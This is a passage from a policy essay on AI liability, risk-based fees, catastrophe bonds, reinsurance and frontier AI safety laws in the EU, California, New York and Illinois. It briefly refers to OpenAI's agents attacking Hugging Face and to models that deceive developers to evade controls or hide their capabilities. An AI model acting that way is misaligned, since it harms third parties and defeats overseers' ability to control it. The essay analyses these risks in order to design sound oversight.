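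Free riding makes that harder. No rival would pay the full $20 million alone. If they split the cost in proportion to their shares, B would pay $8 million for a benefit of $15 million. But B might refuse, knowing that the test is worth $22.5 million to C, D and E combined, so they would still gain by paying for it without B. If every company reasons this way, nobody pays. Five companies can probably negotiate a solution more easily than millions of victims could, although the companies are competitors who don't trust each other.

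The formula for dividing the bill could help if it took the quality of a developer's testing into account. The measures Friedman mentions would instead give smaller developers a smaller share, much like the nuclear fee based on a plant's power, so a careful developer and a careless one of the same size would pay the same amount.

Friedman considers making rivals pay before the responsible developer has run out of money, because its bankruptcy might interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy its assets. This would weaken the developer's incentive. If A had to pay only the first $20 billion, the test would be worth $5 million to it instead of $12.5 million. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that A must repay, and adds that rivals would watch A more closely if they expected it to become careless. Such monitoring depends on rivals being able to see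 what A is doing.

The scheme also depends on someone winning a case against A, and Friedman accepts that rivals will have little to fear if courts rarely hold developers liable.

### Would rivals be allowed to cooperate?

To judge one another's testing, developers would have to share results, report accidents and perhaps test one another's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists these among the useful forms of cooperation and cites a pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. US regulators' guidelines on when competitors could work together applied only until 2024.

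Companies also risk private lawsuits. In September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

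An agreement to run the same biological weapons test seems much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because it needn't reduce what customers get. The testing agreement becomes harder to defend if the companies also agree not to release a model that fails. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the usual legal test, in which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests writing an exemption into the law. That seems necessary, because it would be unfair to make companies pay for their rivals' disasters while threatening them with lawsuits for trying to prevent them. The exemption would need limits so that large developers couldn't use safety rules to keep new competitors out.

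### When the whole industry can't pay

Based on the earlier figures for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, the leading developers might have about $1 trillion between them, before any fall in the value of their assets. That would cover a fifth of the $5 trillion catastrophe in the three-hazard example. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

If developers acted together, a shared limit of $1 trillion would make the catastrophe test worth $250 million to the industry, twice what the injuries test is worth to the developer. A shared limit is one of the few changes to liability that could put the catastrophe test first without a court having to estimate harms that never happened. But the industry would still count only a tenth of what the test is worth to society, and once losses passed $1 trillion it would have no financial reason to prefer a smaller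 disaster. Each developer would also have another reason to keep its assets where claimants couldn't reach them.

### Charging for the risk in advance

In 2024, Trout proposed a way round the limit on what a defendant can pay. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to buy government cover against disasters too large for private insurers. The fee for each training run would be based on the expected harm. In the three-hazard example, a 0.1 per cent chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe would mean a fee of $5 billion. If the fee were adjusted for lower risk, a test that halved the risk would save the developer $2.5 billion, which is what the test is worth to society.

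A charge like this is a Pigouvian tax, which makes someone pay in advance for the harm they can expect to cause others. The government collects the money while the developer is still solvent and the courts still work, so neither q nor A limits the incentive. The fee could even reflect the risk of human extinction, though the government's cover would be worthless if that happened. Trout notes that governments can't pay for existential disasters either.

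The difficult part is estimating the risk. Trout would have a government agency estimate how bad each disaster would be, and regularly survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it is. A scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers:

1. Each expert chooses an answer, such as whether the chance of a particular disaster is above or below 1 in 1,000.
2. Each expert also predicts how many of the others will choose each answer.
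3. Experts earn more if their own answer proves more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the experts predict, on average, that 25 per cent of them will say "above", but 40 per cent do. "Above" is then surprisingly common, so those who chose it earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so an expert who privately believes the risk is high will expect more agreement than other experts predict. Their honest answer is therefore the one they expect to earn the bonus. The method works only if experts expect most of the others to be honest.

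The rule can score experts before any disaster happens, which makes it unusually suitable for this problem. But it rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so the fee will be wrong if all the experts share the same mistake. An estimate of 0.01 per cent would produce a fee of $500 million, and an estimate of 1 per cent a fee of $50 billion, which would take everything the developer in the example had. Trout says the method needs more testing.

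Developers would also want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests much larger rewards for honesty, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The second remedy could tempt developers to exaggerate the risk to raise their rivals' fees. He would therefore make sure most experts were independent, and would fine those who colluded and reward whistleblowers.

Whether the fee would improve testing depends on what it is based on. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. If two developers training models of the same size paid the same fee, neither could lower its fee by testing more carefully. The government's cover would also relieve them of the cost of a catastrophe, so the catastrophe test could be worth less to them than it is now. Trout also mentions individual fees, which would be essential for rewarding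 careful testing. If developers paid before training, they would also need a refund if the finished model tested well. Otherwise, the tests could reduce only their later fees.

He would spend part of the fees on safety research, through a matching scheme that favours projects with many supporters. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project inventing a new test, it would receive $16 million, with the government adding $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The matching scheme addresses the free riding that would trouble Friedman's scheme, although a developer could cheat by posing as several contributors.

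### Catastrophe bonds

Private investors could also put up money in advance. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an article in AI Frontiers, proposes bonds like those that cover hurricanes. Investors pay into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a high return each year. If a disaster defined in the bond's terms happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Victims can be compensated up to the amount in the fund even if the developer is insolvent.

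Reti and Weil estimate that developers would pay 10 to 14 per cent of the cover each year. At that rate, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most a ten-thousandth of a $5 trillion loss. Cover of that size would mostly change who paid for the first small part of a disaster.

The bonds could affect testing through their price. Reti and Weil would charge each developer according to an independent safety index, based partly on tests for dangerous capabilities. If a better score cut the annual cost of $100 million of cover from 14 to 10 per cent, the developer would save $4 million a year. Those savings could pay for a $10 million test within three years, but only if the index counted that test. Investors would still need someone to assess the developers, which is why Trout and colleagues don't think bonds can replace standards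 and audits.

### Public reinsurance

Governments can also insure the insurers. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American business policies typically covered terrorism at no extra cost. The attacks caused $32.5 billion in insured losses, and insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme under which the government pays much of insurers' losses from a major attack, without charging them in advance.

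The programme brought insurers back into the market, but Trout and colleagues call it "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. A similar programme for AI could make insurers less interested in testing. The catastrophe test was worth $500,000 to an insurer with a $2 billion policy, but it would be worth only $100,000 if the government promised to pay 80 per cent of the claim.

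Refusing to offer such cover wouldn't remove the problem, because developers and insurers may expect the government to rescue them anyway. A formal promise at least lets the government ask for something in return, and Trout and colleagues suggest premiums, security requirements and more disclosure. They also suggest that the government give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. Insurers could use those scores to set premiums, which would give developers a financial reason to improve their results on tests that no private company could run.

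## Laws that require the tests directly

A government can also order developers to run particular tests, whether or not the developers benefit from them. Shavell (1984) named four factors in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that determine whether regulation or liability controls a risk better: whether companies or the regulator know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

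### Four factors and three kinds of harm

The table applies the four factors to AI. Each entry gives the approach that the factor favours.

| Factor | Catastrophic harm | Diffuse harm | Uncompensable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Mostly liability | Neither clearly | Mostly liability |
| Ability to pay | Regulation | Neither | Regulation, if many people die |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Regulation, if courts or claimants might not survive | Regulation | Regulation, if nobody would have a claim |
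| Administrative cost | Neither clearly | Regulation | Liability, for individual deaths |

Liability lets the company choose its precautions, which makes good use of what the company knows. A developer knows how it trained its model, what earlier tests found and what a new one would cost. Regulators often know much less. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). But governments know more than developers about weapons, because much of the research is secret. Nobody knows much yet about slow harms such as lost skills, though a public health agency could probably follow thousands of people for years more easily than a developer could.

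Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while regulators have to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. This advantage matters less for frontier AI. Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies fall under California's law, and inspecting all of them would cost far less than hearing millions of small claims.

Low damages for deaths weaken a developer's incentives in much the same way as inability to pay, though they aren't among Shavell's factors. A regulator can avoid that problem by counting each death at the full $14.2 million when it decides whether a test is worth requiring.

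The factors conflict most over catastrophes. The developer in the three-hazard example may know better than anyone how to test for one, but the test is worth only $12.5 million to the developer and $2.5 billion to society. A regulator that cared about the whole $2.5 billion might still order the wrong test. Shavell's 1983 working paper concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. Recent AI laws try to do this while still using developers' knowledge, by requiring them to write and follow their own safety plans.

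### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that arise specifically from those models' capabilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, as its chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Meta declined to sign it in 2025 but must still meet the Act's requirements.

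Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, the environment, privacy and democratic processes.

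The code doesn't name particular tests, but it sets strict requirements for how developers run them. Evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers must try as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a real attacker would, and guard against models that hide what they can do. The code suggests at least 20 working days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations, whereas outside testers have sometimes had three weeks or less. Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable.

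Before releasing a model, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to pass off a weak test as a strong one. The developer may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, using criteria that it sets itself but must justify.

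The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 7 per cent maximum mentioned earlier is for banned uses of AI. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

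### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act place their main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires each of these developers to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it decides whether to release a model. The developer must follow its framework and, with each new model, publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders were involved.

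New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of California's definitions and duties but gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a serious incident. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developer registration opened in November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law.

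| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that developers must assess | Four named risks, plus others they identify | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from one incident | Same as California |
| Who chooses the tests | The developer, under the code's quality standards | The developer | The developer |
| Outside evaluators | Required by the code, with exceptions | Developer describes how it uses them | Same as California |
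| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Neither state prescribes a test or sets a minimum amount of testing. A developer can face a fine for breaking its own framework, so it also has a reason to promise less. A commitment to run 20 difficult tests is much easier to break than a commitment to "appropriate assessment".

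AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, since a test from 2024 might be far too easy for today's models. The argument is weaker against standards like those in the European code, which require a level of thoroughness that rises as testing methods improve.

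### Are the fines large enough?

California's maximum fine is one-thousandth of the $1 billion in damage at which its law treats a risk as catastrophic, and one five-millionth of the $5 trillion catastrophe in the three-hazard example. But a fine for skipping a test doesn't have to match the harm, because the developer pays it whether or not a disaster follows. The fine only has to exceed what the developer saves by skipping the test, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. The great advantage of regulation here is that a moderate fine can work even when no company could pay for the disaster.

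Even by that standard, the American fines look too small. The catastrophe test costs $10 million. If a developer promised to run it and didn't, California could fine it $1 million for that violation, so the developer would save $9 million even if the state was certain to catch it. The state might find other violations, such as a misleading report, but it would need ten in all to cancel the saving.

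Both states originally planned larger penalties. The California State Assembly's analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York had planned penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before reducing them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $10 million fine would just have matched the cost of the test.

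The European maximum is far larger. Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so 3 per cent would be $10.5 billion. Even a one in 1,000 chance of paying that fine would make the $10 million test worthwhile. The Commission may never impose the maximum, but a fine a tenth as large would still be enough if the chance of paying it were one in 100.

### Harms outside the definitions

The "single incident" requirement in the American laws excludes most diffuse harm. If a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides over a year, each death would probably be a separate incident. The $2 billion loss in the three-hazard example, spread over millions of people, wouldn't count either. The Future of Life Institute's model liability bill avoids this problem by adding up harm over 12 months.

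Some sudden disasters fall outside the definitions too. Besides causing enough harm, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft. If a faulty update made a medical chatbot recommend dangerous doses to thousands of patients on the same day, hundreds might die, but an honest mistake about doses isn't any of those things. Neither law covers election manipulation unless it involves one of the listed acts and causes enough deaths, injuries or property damage.

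Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have been a reportable incident under SB 53. No one was reported hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Otherwise, an incident is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute each of these conditions.

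The European code is broader because it doesn't set a minimum number of deaths. It also treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if the damage would be hard to reverse, which helps it cover losses that money can't repair. But it leaves much of the judgment about diffuse harm to the developer. A developer could decide that lost skills or energy use isn't a systemic risk because less capable models cause it too. If the AI Office didn't object, the developer wouldn't have to test for it.

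### Public evaluators and outside auditors

A public evaluator could choose tests by their value to society rather than to the developer. In the three-hazard example, it would run the catastrophe test first, the diffuse-loss test second and the injuries test last. That order would also complement the developer's own testing, since the developer already has good reason to run the injuries test.

New York is setting up a centre at Binghamton University to independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' frameworks, and the state hopes to involve more than 80 researchers (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍*). Chip Dispatch puts the centre's funding at $55 million, which would pay for five tests at the example's price of $10 million each. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with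 a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Evaluators this small can check a few of a developer's most important results, but they can't replace the developer's own testing.

Public evaluators also have their own biases. Voters and journalists will blame an evaluator much more for missing a bioweapon risk than for missing a gradual loss of skill. It might therefore neglect diffuse harm for nearly the same reason as a company that fears lawsuits, since slow harms rarely produce an angry victim with a clear complaint. Legislators could require it to spend part of its budget on long studies of users.

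Illinois instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In July 2026 it became the first state to do so, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the requirement was dropped. New York also dropped audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

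The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law, so they are better placed to catch a developer that skips a test it promised than one that never promised the test. They will also use a narrow definition of catastrophe, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds virtually identical to California's and New York's.

Developers will also choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked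 some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke, but a state could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way.

### Using regulation and liability together

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that society generally gains from using both. Regulators lack perfect information, while companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. An invented example shows how each approach can make up for the other's weakness.

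Suppose a regulator can't tell two developers apart. One has a fairly safe model that would do $40 million of harm on average without testing. The other has a dangerous model that would do $1 billion. Basic tests cost $10 million and halve the harm from either model. Full tests cost $100 million and reduce the harm to $10 million for the safe model and $100 million for the dangerous one. Each developer expects to pay for a quarter of the harm its model does. The table shows the cost of testing plus the harm that remains.

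| Rule | Safe model | Dangerous model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $40 million (no tests) | $200 million (full tests) | $240 million |
| Basic tests required, no liability | $30 million | $510 million | $540 million |
| Full tests required, no liability | $110 million | $200 million | $310 million |
| Basic tests required, plus liability | $30 million | $200 million (full tests) | $230 million |

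Combining a legal minimum with the threat of lawsuits costs least. The minimum makes the first developer run cheap tests that it would otherwise skip, and the threat of lawsuits makes the second do more than the minimum. The regulator can therefore require less than it would have to without that threat.

This works only if the threat of liability influences developers. In the three-hazard example, the developer kept only one two-hundredth of the catastrophe test's social value. If these two developers expected to pay so little, neither would do more than the law required, and the regulator would do better to require full tests from both. For catastrophes, liability may not lead developers to run any tests beyond those that regulators require.

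### Should compliance be a defence?

Developers would like a guarantee that running the required tests protects them from liability. In the two-developer example, that guarantee would raise the total cost from $230 million to $540 million, because the developer with the dangerous model would stop after the basic tests.

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. The main exceptions involve federal law. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the safety of a medical device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it after a detailed review. A year later the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label that the FDA had approved. A full defence makes most sense when a regulator has examined the product closely, and neither California nor New York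 examines and approves frontier models before release.

Both states' laws preserve remedies under other laws, so a developer can't escape a negligence claim just by showing that it followed its framework. New York's law creates no new right for private individuals to sue over violations, which leaves victims to rely on ordinary tort law.

A narrower defence could improve testing for catastrophes. Without the catastrophe test, the developer in the three-hazard example would pay $25 million on average (0.1 per cent × 0.5 × $50 billion). The test halves that amount. If running the test also protected the developer from liability for the catastrophe, the developer would save the full $25 million, twice as much as from the test alone.

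But the developer would then have no legal reason to run a second test, and the victims would lose even the $50 billion they might have recovered. A reliably enforced fine of more than $10 million for skipping the test would also get the developer to run it, without reducing what the victims could recover.
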